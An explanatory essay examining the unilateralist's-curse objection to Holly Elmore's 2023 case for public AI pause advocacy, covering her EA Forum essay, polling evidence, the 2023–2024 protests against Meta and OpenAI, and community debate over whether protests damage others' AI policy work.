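# The unilateralist objection to Holly Elmore's case for public AI pause advocacy

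## What did Holly Elmore argue for in 2023?

Holly Elmore is an American activist who campaigns for a pause in AI development, by which she means an indefinite worldwide halt to work on the most advanced AI models until it is safe to continue. In September 2023 she published an essay on the online Effective Altruism Forum urging people who worry about AI to take this demand to the general public, including through protests. Critics have since raised the unilateralist objection, which is that a few activists were endangering the reputation of everyone who works on AI risk without asking them. The strength of this objection depends largely on what Elmore proposed and to whom.

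Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to do the most good they can. Many came to think that advanced AI might kill or permanently disempower humanity, and took up work on AI safety. In 2023 that mostly meant technical research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) or quiet policy work. Few of them tried to persuade the public. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, an interview from early 2024, Elmore said the usual reason was that people in the field believed the public could not follow the issue, and that politicians would think the field's members were crazy and stop listening.

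OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made the subject easier to raise. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. It asked governments to step in if the labs would not act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but no lab stopped.

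The letter did start an argument inside EA. That September, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism invited eleven people to debate a pause on the EA Forum. The blogger Scott Alexander reported that everyone involved thought AI was dangerous, but they could not agree on what "pause" meant or whether one would make things better (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2023). Elmore posted her contribution on 20 September (EA Forum, *AI Pause Debate*, 2023). Much of the debate was about whether a pause would be good policy. Elmore thought it would, but she wrote mainly about whether campaigning for one was good strategy.

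### An organiser changes causes

Elmore has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard, where she helped run the EA group from 2014 to 2020. She then researched wild animal welfare at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close ties to EA, and came to doubt that the cause was promising. When the open letter appeared and polls showed wide support for a pause, she assumed that the AI safety field would appeal to the public. It mostly didn't, and she left her job to do public advocacy herself.

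In July 2023, Elmore wrote on the funding site Manifund (2023) that several people had told her they were afraid to displease the AI companies, which might then refuse to cooperate with them or with the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that was testing companies' models for dangerous abilities. She asked how good such tests could be if the testers had to keep the companies happy. She thought these relationships were worth keeping, but that somebody should state the strongest demand openly, and that she could do so because she had no attachments in the field. Her lack of attachments also meant she had less to lose than the people whose relationships she might strain.

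### Pressure from outside

The essay opens with advocacy campaigns that succeeded. Elmore argued that American abolitionists built the public will to end slavery and that the National Woman's Party pressed President Woodrow Wilson and the legislatures into supporting votes for women. Temperance campaigners won Prohibition, and Mothers Against Drunk Driving helped to win a legal drinking age of 21. Because she picked only successes, readers can't judge from them how often campaigns fail. Prohibition is also an odd example, though she was claiming only that advocates can get what they ask for, whether or not it is wise. Her argument didn't depend on a high success rate, because she thought even a modest chance of tipping the balance was worth taking when so much was at stake and so few people were doing the work.

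Elmore also thought AI risk had just entered the Overton window, the range of positions that the public and politicians treat as open to discussion. In her view, only quiet work could have succeeded before 2023, and people in the field had kept the habit after the reason for it was gone.

To describe what they were missing, she borrowed a distinction from other social movements. An inside game seeks change from within institutions, for example by advising officials or taking a job at an AI company, while an outside game puts pressure on those institutions from outside. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes the field's past in much the same way, so she did not caricature it.

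Her model was the campaign for farm animals, where she placed groups along a spectrum. Towards the inside end are organisations such as The Humane League, which negotiates with food companies for specific improvements in how they keep animals. Further out is Direct Action Everywhere, whose members might break into a factory farm at night, carry off some animals and film the conditions. A company that faces only The Humane League can refuse at little cost. A company that also fears the night-time film has a reason to settle, and The Humane League is the group it can settle with. (The Humane League holds protests of its own, a point Elmore made to people who wanted an AI version of it without the protests.)

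As this example shows, outsiders can make the insiders' requests harder to refuse and make them look moderate by comparison. Elmore expected both effects in AI. If enough voters were alarmed, she suggested, the companies might beg ARC to inspect their models, because a clean inspection would relieve the public pressure on them. Politicians with worried constituents would have more room to resist the industry's lobbyists. Even clumsy regulation might help. She cited an American environmental law under which federal agencies must assess the effects of certain projects before building, a process that takes them 3.4 years on average. She saw a delay of that length as very welcome when some experts expected catastrophic AI within five years.

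Elmore's analogy to animal advocacy has a weakness, which she partly acknowledged. As she noted on Manifund, radical groups such as PETA were already active when effective altruists entered the field, so EA could negotiate and leave the protests to others. AI had hardly any such groups. The same small community would have to supply both the negotiators and the protesters, and a company or an official might find them harder to tell apart.

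### Why "pause"

Elmore wanted a demand that would still work when repeated by people who knew little about AI. She rejected "Align AI" because alignment is a subtle idea, and people who misunderstood it could end up backing bad policies. "Regulate AI" could mean almost anything. "Pause AI" was short, and she thought it hard to misread in a harmful way. She answered the complaint that it lacked detail by saying that legislators write the details anyway, and that a campaigner's job is to show what the public wants the law to achieve.

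Elmore's call for a pause was meant to shift the burden of proof to AI companies. In 2023 a company could build a more powerful model unless somebody showed that it was dangerous, and Elmore wanted the company to show first that it was safe. She expected the demand to be useful even if no government agreed to it, because once people took "don't build it yet" as the starting point, licensing or monitoring would look like a concession to the industry.

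Elmore also thought a pause was feasible for the time being. Training a leading model took enormous computing power, Nvidia had a near monopoly on the chips, and only a few companies could afford to try, so governments would have few places to monitor. Some people in the field preferred to wait and stop just short of superintelligence, when researchers could learn the most from the models. Elmore answered that nobody knew where that line was, and that a pause that broke down so close to superintelligence would be far more dangerous than one with a larger safety margin. She also thought it risky to try to time a pause exactly, because nobody could say how long it would take to win support for one and put it in place.

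The participants in the debate, all specialists or close to it, could not agree on what "pause" meant. In The Inside View interview, Elmore complained that Alexander's term "surgical pause", for a brief stop at a carefully chosen moment, was causing her a lot of problems because people kept asking why she didn't support that instead. Her claim that "pause" is hard to misread still holds in a narrower form, since someone who hears the word and imagines six months has misunderstood her but has not come away wanting anything that makes AI more dangerous.

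### What the polls measured

Much of this argument depended on a receptive public, and Elmore cited polls from the spring and summer of 2023 as evidence of one. She wrote that 76% of American adults worried about extinction from machine intelligence. The figure comes from a YouGov survey of 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours caution. According to AIPI's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, 76% of respondents believed that AI "could eventually pose a threat" to the existence of the human race, which people can believe without worrying about it. Elmore also cited 82% support for going "slowly and deliberately", but those respondents had first read brief arguments, according to AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023).

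Elmore put public support for a pause at 58 to 61%, depending on the wording. In April, YouGov asked 1,000 adult citizens about a pause, using three versions of the question. Support was 57% with no arguments attached, 61% when the question mentioned the open letter, and 60% when it also mentioned the letter's critics, so the low end of Elmore's range was one point too high. Rethink Priorities, by then her former employer, asked 2,444 people a more neutrally worded question and found 51% in favour and 25% against. All four versions found majority support, so the result did not depend on a particular phrasing.

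The polls showed support for something milder than what she was asking for, though. YouGov asked about a six-month pause on "some kinds" of AI development. When AIPI asked about a legally enforced pause on advanced research, 49% were in favour. AI Impacts reviewed some 28 surveys and concluded that most Americans backed a pause on some AI development but not a ban on AI, and that fewer than 1% named AI as the most important political issue. Rethink Priorities found that 72% worried about AI little or not at all in daily life. An organiser could find this encouraging, since people who half agree are easier to persuade than opponents. But nobody had shown in 2023 that these people would be persuaded, or that politicians had anything to fear from them if they weren't.

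### The costs she conceded

Elmore named politicisation as the biggest danger of going public. Her worst fear was that Donald Trump would say he wanted to "Pause AI". The phrase would immediately signal party loyalty, and his opponents would start to find fast AI development attractive. She saw little anyone could do to rule this out. She argued that AI would become political whether or not her side took part, and that a broad coalition would at least be harder to pigeonhole. She also agreed that protesters could embarrass the insiders, but thought this harm was shrinking as more people joined the conversation.

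A pause could also create a "hardware overhang", which is computing power that builds up, or becomes more useful, while a rule prevents developers from using it. Suppose governments cap the size of training runs for four years, and better algorithms double what a given amount of computing can achieve each year. By the end, a run at the cap can achieve what would have taken 16 times as much computing at the start. If governments then lift the cap and a company trains on ten times as much hardware, its effective computing power jumps 160-fold in one step, with no intermediate models to learn from. Elmore accepted that an overhang could conceivably make a pause too dangerous to attempt. She proposed letting the cap rise on a fixed schedule, an idea she took from the researcher Jaime Sevilla. That would shrink the jump, but a rising cap is a slowdown, which is hard to reconcile with a demand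 for an indefinite halt.

She weighed these costs against what she predicted would happen if nobody went public. AI companies would control what the public heard about AI. Effective altruists would keep helping these companies and get little of the influence they had hoped for in return. People would come to like and depend on advanced AI, and by the time the danger was clear, it might be too late to ask for a pause.

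### From proposal to protest

Elmore had been working on pause advocacy for months before the essay appeared. In July she had asked donors on Manifund for $85,000 to cover six months: $50,000 for salary, $10,000 for travel, $10,000 for events and supplies, and a $15,000 buffer. She wanted to build a class of voters who, like ordinary environmentalists, understand the main issues without being experts. Her ideas ranged from writing for the press to "stunts" such as suing AI labs for building weapons of mass destruction. She admitted that her biggest gap was expertise in machine learning and AI safety.

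The application form included a question about how the project could do harm, and Elmore answered it at some length. She began with overhang, then mentioned and rejected the worry that extreme demands hurt moderate ones. She took more seriously the chance that thinking about public relations would make the community less honest with itself, and she allowed that bringing the issue into politics might have "many toxic effects". She had therefore considered the risk to others before she acted, but she did not describe any way for them to weigh in on the decision.

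Elmore held her first protest on 29 September 2023 outside Meta's office in San Francisco. Meta was publishing the weights of its Llama language models, the numbers that make a trained model work, and anyone who has the weights can remove the safety measures. The protesters called this "irreversible proliferation". insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023) identified them only as "concerned citizens" and named Elmore as the organiser. PauseAI, the international group that Joep Meindertsma founded, includes the event in its list of protests but notes that it was not officially a PauseAI protest. By Elmore's count, 25 people came. PauseAI's list includes an earlier protest at OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May, though Elmore remembered hers as perhaps the first AI safety protest in the United States.

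The Meta protest had a narrower aim than a pause, and it drew a wider group. Matthew Barnett, another participant in the Forum debate, said he would attend although he was vaguely against trying to stop AI development at that point. The message was also harder to get right. In a comment on *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)* (Elmore, 2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that Elmore was calling existing models "unsafe" when the serious danger lay in future ones. He also pointed out that she was accusing Meta of not being open-source enough while demanding that it release less. Elmore dropped the accusation about open source as too confusing, but kept the claim that existing models were unsafe.

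The next protest, on 21 October, was international and took place shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. Organisers gave different counts of the countries involved. Campaign for AI Safety (2023) listed seven in an early plan. On 12 October, Miller, Elmore and joepio (Meindertsma's forum name) (2023) also announced seven in *The International PauseAI Protest*, while PauseAI (2023) announced eight in its press release, with Jerusalem and Berlin among the cities. The day before the event, Elmore (2023), in *TOMORROW*, listed seven places in six countries: San Francisco, Boston, London, The Hague, Melbourne, Ottawa and Copenhagen. She later spoke of seven protests in all, so seven is probably the right number of protests, and Jerusalem and Berlin seem to have dropped out.

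One attendee estimated in a comment on *TOMORROW* that 30 to 40 people came to the San Francisco protest. He guessed that two or three thousand passers-by noticed them in two hours. Elmore estimated that each of her two protests cost about $2,000, excluding her salary. The attendee replied that the protesters bore most of the cost, and that valuing their time at $100 an hour brought the total to over $10,000. Forty people for two hours at that rate comes to $8,000, so his total is roughly right. Reporters had shown more interest in the Meta protest. Elmore thought this was partly because it had an obvious opponent.

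The attendee also estimated that about 80% of the crowd were people he already knew from the Bay Area's EA, rationalist and AI alignment circles. Miller, Elmore and their co-authors had anticipated this nine days before the protest, when they listed as an open question whether a movement made up mostly of effective altruists, but without the EA name, would use up EA's political capital.

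## Was it wrong to protest without the community's agreement?

Seven years before Elmore's first protest, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) described a problem they named the unilateralist's curse, in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It can arise when people share a goal and any one of them can take a step that affects the whole group. Each decides by her own judgement, which is sometimes wrong. If the step is harmful, most of the group may see this and hold back, but it will still happen if one person overrates it. This can occur even when nobody in the group is selfish or has worse judgement than the rest.

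One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859, partly to hunt them. Plenty of other people could have brought in rabbits but hadn't. His rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Suppose that a protest would do more harm than good, and that each of 20 possible organisers independently has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it would help. The chance that all 20 hold back is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 64%. With only five possible organisers, it is about 23%. If the protest would do good, having many possible organisers helps, because somebody will almost certainly act even if several are too timid.

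In the general version, each person's estimate is the true value of the step, V, plus a random error, and she acts if her estimate is above zero. F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x. When V is negative, each person wrongly acts with probability p = 1 − F(−V), and the probability that at least one of N people wrongly acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If the errors follow a bell curve and the true value is one standard deviation below zero, p is about 16%. With four people, the chance that at least one wrongly acts is about 50%.

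All of this assumes that people make their mistakes independently. If the 20 organisers got their opinion of protests from the same few friends, they would tend to be right or wrong together, and the 64% would fall towards 5%.

### Lifting the curse

Bostrom and colleagues proposed a principle of conformity, under which people in this situation should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. The obvious first step is to share information and reasoning, which may resolve the disagreement. But this takes time, and people often still disagree afterward.

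Somebody who can't consult the others can adjust her own estimate of how good the action is. Her decision matters only if everyone else has decided against acting, so she should ask how good the action is likely to be if she is the most optimistic person in the group. In one version of the model, where 1 is the typical size of an error, each of two people should act only if the action seems better than neutral by at least 0.54. With four people, the threshold is 1. According to *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, people often forget this adjustment and assume the curse affects any group, however rational its members.

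She can also keep her opinion and let the group decide, through a vote, an imagined vote, or existing laws and customs. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the bias, because height has nothing to do with optimism. In a more practical example, American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to stop recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety together. They held to this until the Asilomar conference the following February, where attendees agreed on guidelines.

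Bostrom and colleagues, who proposed the principle of conformity, admitted that some historical cases count against it. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this admission. Bostrom and colleagues explained such cases by suggesting that people may remember the successful mavericks and forget the others. They also suggested that past societies discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse did some good by counteracting this. Where people are already too reluctant to act alone, the principle of conformity makes them more reluctant.

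The curse also works in reverse when any one person can block an action. *The Unilateralist's Curse*, a short explainer on the EA Forum, gives the example of a fund whose managers must all approve a grant, so one objector can block a grant that nine others support. Likewise, if everyone worried about AI had to agree before anybody could protest, the person most pessimistic about protesting would decide, so the theory doesn't support a veto over protests.

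### Blockades

The unilateralist's curse came up on the EA Forum in a discussion of much more disruptive tactics than Elmore's. After the 2023 open letter, Alistair Stewart asked why nobody was using civil disobedience to win a pause, and listed options from pickets to sabotage. A commenter replied that this was potentially "a unilateralist-curse-type situation". He imagined many people considering a blockade of OpenAI's offices, with most deciding against it because it might turn OpenAI's engineers against safety work or make alignment research look crazy, but a small minority doing it anyway. He advised anyone tempted to act to talk to a larger group first.

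Stewart asked whether the same applied to climate protests. The commenter thought it applied less, because experts broadly agree that carbon dioxide is harmful and there have been so many climate protests that one more is unlikely to set the tone. He added that even a clumsy climate policy usually cuts emissions somewhat, while a clumsy AI policy might not help at all. He wasn't discussing Elmore's lawful protests, but they were among the first on AI safety, so his point about setting the tone applies to them too.

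A blockade fits the theory behind the unilateralist objection better than a rally does. Remmelt (2024), in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, announced a peaceful sit-in at the company's gate by Stop AI, a separate group. Stop AI's press release claimed that a small group could "very easily" stop the development of human-level AI by repeatedly blocking entrances. If that were true, a handful of people could decide for everyone, whereas Elmore's protesters could only ask for a pause.

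### The Pentagon protest

In February 2024, Elmore was accused by name of acting unilaterally. She had planned a general protest at OpenAI for the 12th. In January, OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, the rules for people who use its public service, and *TIME* reported that it was taking the Pentagon as a client. Elmore made ending that relationship the protest's "small ask" and kept a pause as the "big ask".

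Elmore's press release wrongly said that OpenAI had changed its charter, the document that sets out the company's mission. OpenAI had edited its rules for customers, which was a much less serious step. In *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, a thread of her short posts, she explained that she had quoted the charter in an early draft and then started using the word for both documents. When she noticed the mistake, she spent hours correcting every copy she could find and told the protesters' group chat, and the protest went ahead.

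Mikhail Samin, who was working on a website about an AI moratorium, attended the protest. In *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project*, Samin (2024) accepted that the charter error was an honest mistake and that Elmore had corrected it, but objected that the remaining wording still suggested OpenAI had changed its rules to do military work. The company had announced a cybersecurity project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and was discussing how to prevent suicide among veterans. Its policy still prohibited customers from using the service to develop weapons, and the old policy would not have stopped OpenAI from making a separate agreement with the Pentagon.

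Samin had some evidence that the wording misled people. Three participants told him the next day that they were surprised to learn what the work was. Three or four pro-Palestinian activists had come to protest against military uses of AI that might be helping Israel. His housemate lost interest in going after hearing the details. Samin thought an organiser should want people to become keener to attend as they learn more, but some became less keen.

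He asked the community to find a way of preventing "unilateral decisions with bad consequences" and thought stronger norms about acting alone might have helped. In the comments under *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project*, he said this could be as modest as asking outsiders to check the final text, and didn't have to involve a central body that approves press releases.

Elmore had seen a draft and rejected the idea before he published it. She wrote that PauseAI US was "not an EA org" and did not need EA approval for its programme, and that her being an effective altruist did not bind it to the movement's norms. She was right that EA had no authority over PauseAI US. But the unilateralist's curse depends on people sharing a goal and being able to damage each other's work, and an independent organisation can do both as easily as an EA one.

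She conceded much of the criticism of the wording. She had not expected readers to assume that the work involved weapons, and her proofreaders, who knew the issue as well as she did, had not warned her. She said that if she had been thinking more clearly, she would have cut the language implying that OpenAI was a hypocrite. She still thought the demand was sound, because harmless work for the military could lead to further military work.

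Samin replied that he had warned her on 31 January that the message might mislead people. Elmore said she had told him weeks before the protest that she had made her decisions and wanted no more of his input. He denied this and offered to show their messages to a third party. Another commenter, Lucie Philippon, thought a misunderstanding was more likely than a lie.

Other commenters mostly agreed that the wording was poor but disagreed about how much it mattered. Jason found it "significantly misleading" but wouldn't call it deceptive, because that was a judgement about Elmore's intentions. He warned that people who think both sides are spinning the facts tend to do nothing, which suits the more powerful side. Habryka, who had been to an earlier PauseAI protest, stayed away from this one, worried that organisers would use his presence as support for demands unrelated to a pause. JWS called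 the affair a storm in a teacup and asked whether Samin wanted the Centre for Effective Altruism to scan every press release. He thought communities enforce norms by arguing about them, as everyone was already doing. *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project* also appeared on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. A self-described outsider there found the teacup remark baffling, and wrote that this was exactly the kind of thing that would make someone lose credibility with him.

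Samin had a good objection to the flyer, but it doesn't show that Elmore needed permission to protest. He wrote that he would have had no problem with the protest if she had gone back to her original, more general message, and he had encouraged people to attend anyway. A committee of insiders could have approved the same flyer, as her proofreaders did. Testing drafts on people from different parts of the intended audience, as Jason suggested, would probably have caught the problem without giving anyone a veto.

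### How well does the theory fit?

Neither Samin nor the commenter on blockades checked Elmore's protests against each of the theory's conditions, so the comparison here is not theirs. The closest model is *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about campaigning for AI systems that might deserve moral consideration. It opens with ten organisations, each deciding whether to bring their cause into national politics. Each has a 10% chance of deciding wrongly, so if going political is a mistake, there is only about a 35% chance that all ten avoid it. If they check their own and each other's reasoning and cut the error rate to 3%, that chance rises to about 74%.

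Elmore and her critics all wanted to avoid a catastrophe from AI, but they weighed some things differently. In October 2023 the LessWrong user jacobjacob brought her together with Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, for *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*. Elmore described herself as more risk-averse than many of their friends, while Miles stressed what people lose when useful technology arrives late. She also suspected that people avoided advocacy because they feared for their job prospects, though she had no idea how realistic that fear was. If she was right, many of them shared a bias, and a vote does little to correct a bias that most voters share.

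Their judgements were uncertain. Miles was convinced that a pause would be better than no pause, but not that campaigning for one would make the world better. With advocacy, he said, "it feels so hard to even know the sign of anything". This uncertainty makes the curse stronger. If five people judge no better than a coin toss, there is a 97% chance that at least one of them will favour a harmful protest. But the disapproval of the other four is then no more reliable, so the optimist has little to learn from it.

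The condition that one person can act for everyone fits only partly. Elmore could call a protest by herself, but 25 people had to decide to join her at Meta. That requirement is still easy to meet, and the digital minds essay notes that much the same problem arises when an action needs two people instead of one. More importantly, she could not pause AI herself. Governments would have to do that, and many other people would weigh the idea first. She could create only the publicity without their agreement, along with any harm it did to others in the field.

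That harm would fall on people who had not chosen to risk it. Elmore had accepted that protests might embarrass the insiders, though whether protests actually damage other people's policy work is a separate question. She also had less to lose than the insiders did. The digital minds essay warns that people who act alone will tend to be those most comfortable with risk, and may also carry out the plan less well.

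Bostrom and colleagues thought the unilateralist's curse was milder when people can undo their actions. An organiser can stop holding protests, but she can't easily make an issue non-partisan again after the parties have taken sides. Elmore's own worst fear was that the issue would become partisan, though a few dozen people with signs were unlikely to cause this by themselves.

### "Nobody else will actually do it"

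Elmore told Miles that people kept sending her advice on how to run a protest, "but nobody else will actually do it." She had looked for a campaign to join, but nobody else in the Bay Area was willing to do public advocacy, and she took this as a sign that the work was neglected. But Austin could have said the same about importing rabbits, since nobody else was doing that either. When capable people who share your goals have all left something undone, they may have had a good reason.

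Whether it was wrong depends on why others in the community hadn't protested. Miles said he had an aesthetic impulse that "advocacy is dumb", and he compared careful thinking to a clean room and politics to mud wrestling. By the end he still didn't want to do advocacy himself, but he wanted somebody to. If Elmore had assumed that everyone who stayed home opposed protests, she would have been wrong about him.

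She also said that she had deferred too much earlier, assuming that people who knew more about AI must have a reason for avoiding politics. If others were deferring in the same way, many people in the field stayed silent for a long time without judging for themselves whether political advocacy was a good idea.

There were also signs of the pressure to conform that Bostrom and colleagues worried about. Miles compared going into advocacy to coming to school in a clown suit, and Elmore agreed. In June 2025, kokotajlod, who had worked at OpenAI, commented on *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes* that AI companies had made it uncool to say that racing ahead had a good chance of killing everyone. He added that peer pressure and money strongly affect even people who think they are immune. Esben Kran, a technical researcher, said the policy professionals he met were scared to mention extinction or a pause.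 These are the impressions of people who sympathised with Elmore, but they suggest that more pressure to conform could easily have done harm in this field.

### Whose agreement?

The objection assumes that Elmore was in the minority. In the same 2025 thread, a commenter, Denkenberger, asked her whether she had seen any community polls. He guessed that most effective altruists and rationalists would oppose a pause but would also dislike AI companies' racing and resistance to regulation. Neither gave a figure, so in this thread the assumption is supported only by his guess.

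A poll about a pause would also not have measured support for campaigning for one, because people can support a policy and doubt the campaign for it, as Miles did. A co-organiser of the October 2023 protest, by contrast, told Elmore that he was unsure about a pause but more confident that advocating one was good.

Bostrom and colleagues left open who should vote on such a step, whether everyone able to take it, everyone competent to judge it, or everyone it affects. An AI catastrophe would affect everyone, and the 2023 polls found majorities for some kind of pause. This weakens the claim that effective altruists alone were entitled to decide, though public support for a pause doesn't amount to approval of Elmore's tactics.

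Elmore and Denkenberger also disagreed about the researcher Carl Shulman, who had argued against an early pause. Elmore said Shulman had told her he meant that unilateral pauses would be bad. In a unilateral pause, a single company or country stops while its rivals continue. PauseAI does not ask for that, and a person can campaign alone for a pause that binds everyone. But Denkenberger quoted Shulman saying that an early pause would be far down his list of requests to policymakers because it would use up political goodwill. That objection does apply to Elmore's campaign, since others in the field might have preferred to use the same goodwill for something else.

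If the worry is about using up shared goodwill, though, it also applies to insiders. A lobbyist who asks officials for modest rules affects what they will think of stronger ones. Someone who takes a safety job at an AI company may help it move faster or look more responsible. Miles doubted that even warning the companies was clearly good, because they also learn from it how powerful the technology could be. Samin complained that the community had no mechanism for checking what its members told the public, and it is hard to see what mechanism checked these quieter choices. Protests are more visible and so easier to object to, but a quiet mistake inside an AI company could be harder to reverse.

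Elmore owed other people in the field a serious hearing, and she had reason to require stronger evidence than her own optimism before going ahead. She did not have to put the protests to a vote, because nobody knew how to hold one. By her own estimate, she spent about eight hours answering Samin's questions about the direction of her protests, so she was not refusing to listen. She said she might have missed something useful by cutting the conversation short, but would make the same decision about her time again.

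## Do protests harm other people's work on AI policy?

In her 2023 essay, Elmore wrote that people had told her many times since April that protesters would damage the work of everyone else who worried about AI. They expected this to happen in several ways, such as a company shutting out safety researchers or an official deciding that everybody who talks about AI risk is a crank. Protests could cause one of these harms without the others.

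### Access to AI companies

Elmore most often heard the worry that AI companies would stop cooperating with the AI safety community if some of its members were uncooperative. She answered with an example from animal advocacy. Tyson Foods, a large American meat producer, had invested in a start-up developing meat that doesn't require slaughter. The Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to conventional meat, celebrated the investment while The Humane League was targeting Tyson on social media. In Elmore's experience, radical vegans made it easier for "the reasonable ones" to get into institutions.

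Tyson could evidently tell the two groups apart, but it presumably also hoped to make money from the start-up. An AI company that lets outsiders test its models benefits less from the arrangement and could more easily end it.

One commenter on the essay wanted to protect the political progress of 2023. Congress was discussing AI in a sensible and bipartisan way, the president of the European Commission had raised the risk of extinction in the European Parliament, and Britain was about to host its AI summit. The commenter asked whether Microsoft executives would still have signed the Center for AI Safety's statement if protests had begun six months earlier. The one-sentence statement, from May 2023, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

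The executives signed the statement even though the Future of Life Institute had published its open letter demanding a pause two months before, and protesters had gathered at OpenAI earlier in May 2023. This is only weak evidence that a bigger campaign would have been harmless, because the protest was tiny and an open letter is less confrontational than a protest.

Companies can also respond to pressure in opposite ways. Miller and colleagues, including Elmore, noted that calling for a pause might push companies to try harder on safety even if a pause was a bad idea, or might make them hostile to people worried about extinction even if a pause was a good one. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a catalogue of disputes over AI, includes examples of companies yielding to pressure and resisting it. Google announced in 2018 that it would not renew a contested military contract. In a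 different dispute, companies accepted a contract that barred them from halting services in response to boycott pressure. Much of the pressure in these cases came from the companies' own employees, who are harder to exclude than a visiting safety researcher.

### Guilt by association

Elmore had also heard that uncouth advocates would upset relationships in Washington. She thought this was possible. But she thought the newcomers were mostly where the current insiders had been about five years earlier, and would probably catch up. In any case, she thought the field was becoming too large for outsiders to judge it by one member.

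She added that animal advocates rarely express this fear, but two commenters contradicted her. One, named David, had often heard it. He had met people who were less receptive to his arguments about animal welfare because other vegans had yelled expletives at them. The other had campaigned for a ban on fur farming. People often replied that they didn't support "our" tactics, meaning spilling paint on fur coats and letting animals out of cages. The commenter's organisation had never done either. Both stories are about ordinary people, and an official who meets lobbyists every week may be better at telling groups apart. But the stories show that the public sometimes blames moderates for what radicals did.

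By November 2024, critics were making the complaint about PauseAI by name. Replying to Eevee's (2024) EA Forum post *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?*, Marcus Abramovitch wrote that the group's "juvenile stunts" made effective altruists and AI safety advocates look less serious. He said its protesters called Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI and Anthropic, evil. When asked for evidence, he linked to a video of a protest, but Søren Elverlin pointed out that nobody from PauseAI calls either man evil in it. Abramovitch accepted that he might have misremembered. The protesters had chanted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral "suck", and that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, were reckless.

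Abramovitch thought he was still "directionally correct", since chants like these would make the cause look ridiculous to people who knew little about it. Ben West found "reckless" tame for a protest and could imagine a successful grassroots movement chanting it. The correction matters because calling somebody reckless criticizes his conduct, which is much closer to what PauseAI's supporters believe than calling him evil. Abramovitch offered his own impression of the video rather than evidence of how onlookers or officials had reacted.

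An anonymous commenter in Eevee's thread made the more practical complaint that the PauseAI staff meeting congressional offices had little experience in Washington and might be meeting the wrong offices or the wrong people in them. The commenter thought two well-connected professionals would be better value than a group of juniors. Greg Colbourn, who supported PauseAI, replied that it was hard to find such people who were willing to go all out for a pause. This criticism would apply even if PauseAI had never held a protest.

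### Party politics

Elmore had argued that AI would become political with or without activists. The commenter who wanted to protect the progress of 2023 replied that politicisation comes in degrees and takes many forms, some of which still let politicians discuss an issue reasonably. This is a good reply, because even if an issue is certain to become political, protests could make the debate more bitter or make it turn bitter sooner.

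In Eevee's thread, Matrice Jacobine worried that copyright lobbyists and opponents of AI-generated art might steer the kind of broad coalition Elmore wanted towards campaigning against image generators, which have little to do with extinction, or for rules that hurt independent safety researchers who depend on open datasets. Jason, another commenter, replied that if people worried about extinction were too weak to steer a coalition, they were probably also too weak to beat the AI companies alone.

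David T, who is not the David from 2023, thought protests might provoke the AI industry, which had more money and better connections, into lobbying harder. He also noted that the incoming Trump administration was very hostile to warnings of doom and saw partisan advantage in rejecting them. In a discussion of *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, a defender of advocacy argued that it is harmless when aimed at both parties. But even if advocates mean no harm, they can't control which party adopts their slogan.

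### Tone

David's main concern in 2023 was that activism could become hostile. He did not object to public campaigning, and cited Martin Luther King as an activist who condemned racism clearly while appealing to cooperation and respect. He thought King had done more good for African Americans than Malcolm X, and guessed that the animal charity Mercy for Animals had done more for animals than PETA. He argued that confrontation makes people emotional and worse at finding the truth, and that it can escalate into spite or even violence. He added that a considerate movement can become confrontational more easily than a confrontational one can become considerate.

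Elmore agreed that friendly tactics should come first and said she would be relieved if they kept working. There was so little public advocacy on AI that even the blandest kind would widen the debate. But she wouldn't permanently rule out hostile tactics, because she thought they sometimes work where nothing else does. She believed people tell themselves they hate PETA while moving towards its position. She also thought effective altruists should see the AI companies' behaviour as hostile and reckless.

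This made the commenter who had asked about Microsoft worry that Elmore would lose patience with considerate advocacy too quickly. Elmore replied that she had meant the opposite, and added that advocacy must never become violent.

PauseAI has kept to that line, but it can't choose everyone who joins its discussions. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a man linked to a violent attack in 2026 had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over the previous couple of years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence, intimidation and harassment. An open organisation will always carry some risk of this, however politely its members behave.

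### Crying wolf

A public alarm could also cost the field trust later if nothing terrible happens soon. Jacobine accused PauseAI of copying the climate movement without what made it credible, a scientific consensus. Blockading an AI company over extinction in 2024, Jacobine wrote, was like staging an Extinction Rebellion protest in the mid-19th century. (The blockades were Stop AI's, not PauseAI's, but the point about consensus doesn't depend on them.)

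Colbourn thought a better comparison was the late 1980s, when the climate scientist James Hansen testified to the US Senate. Elmore joined the thread in May 2025 and asked how people think a consensus comes about. In her view, it takes people who act as though the issue matters and challenge the industry's attempts to confuse it.

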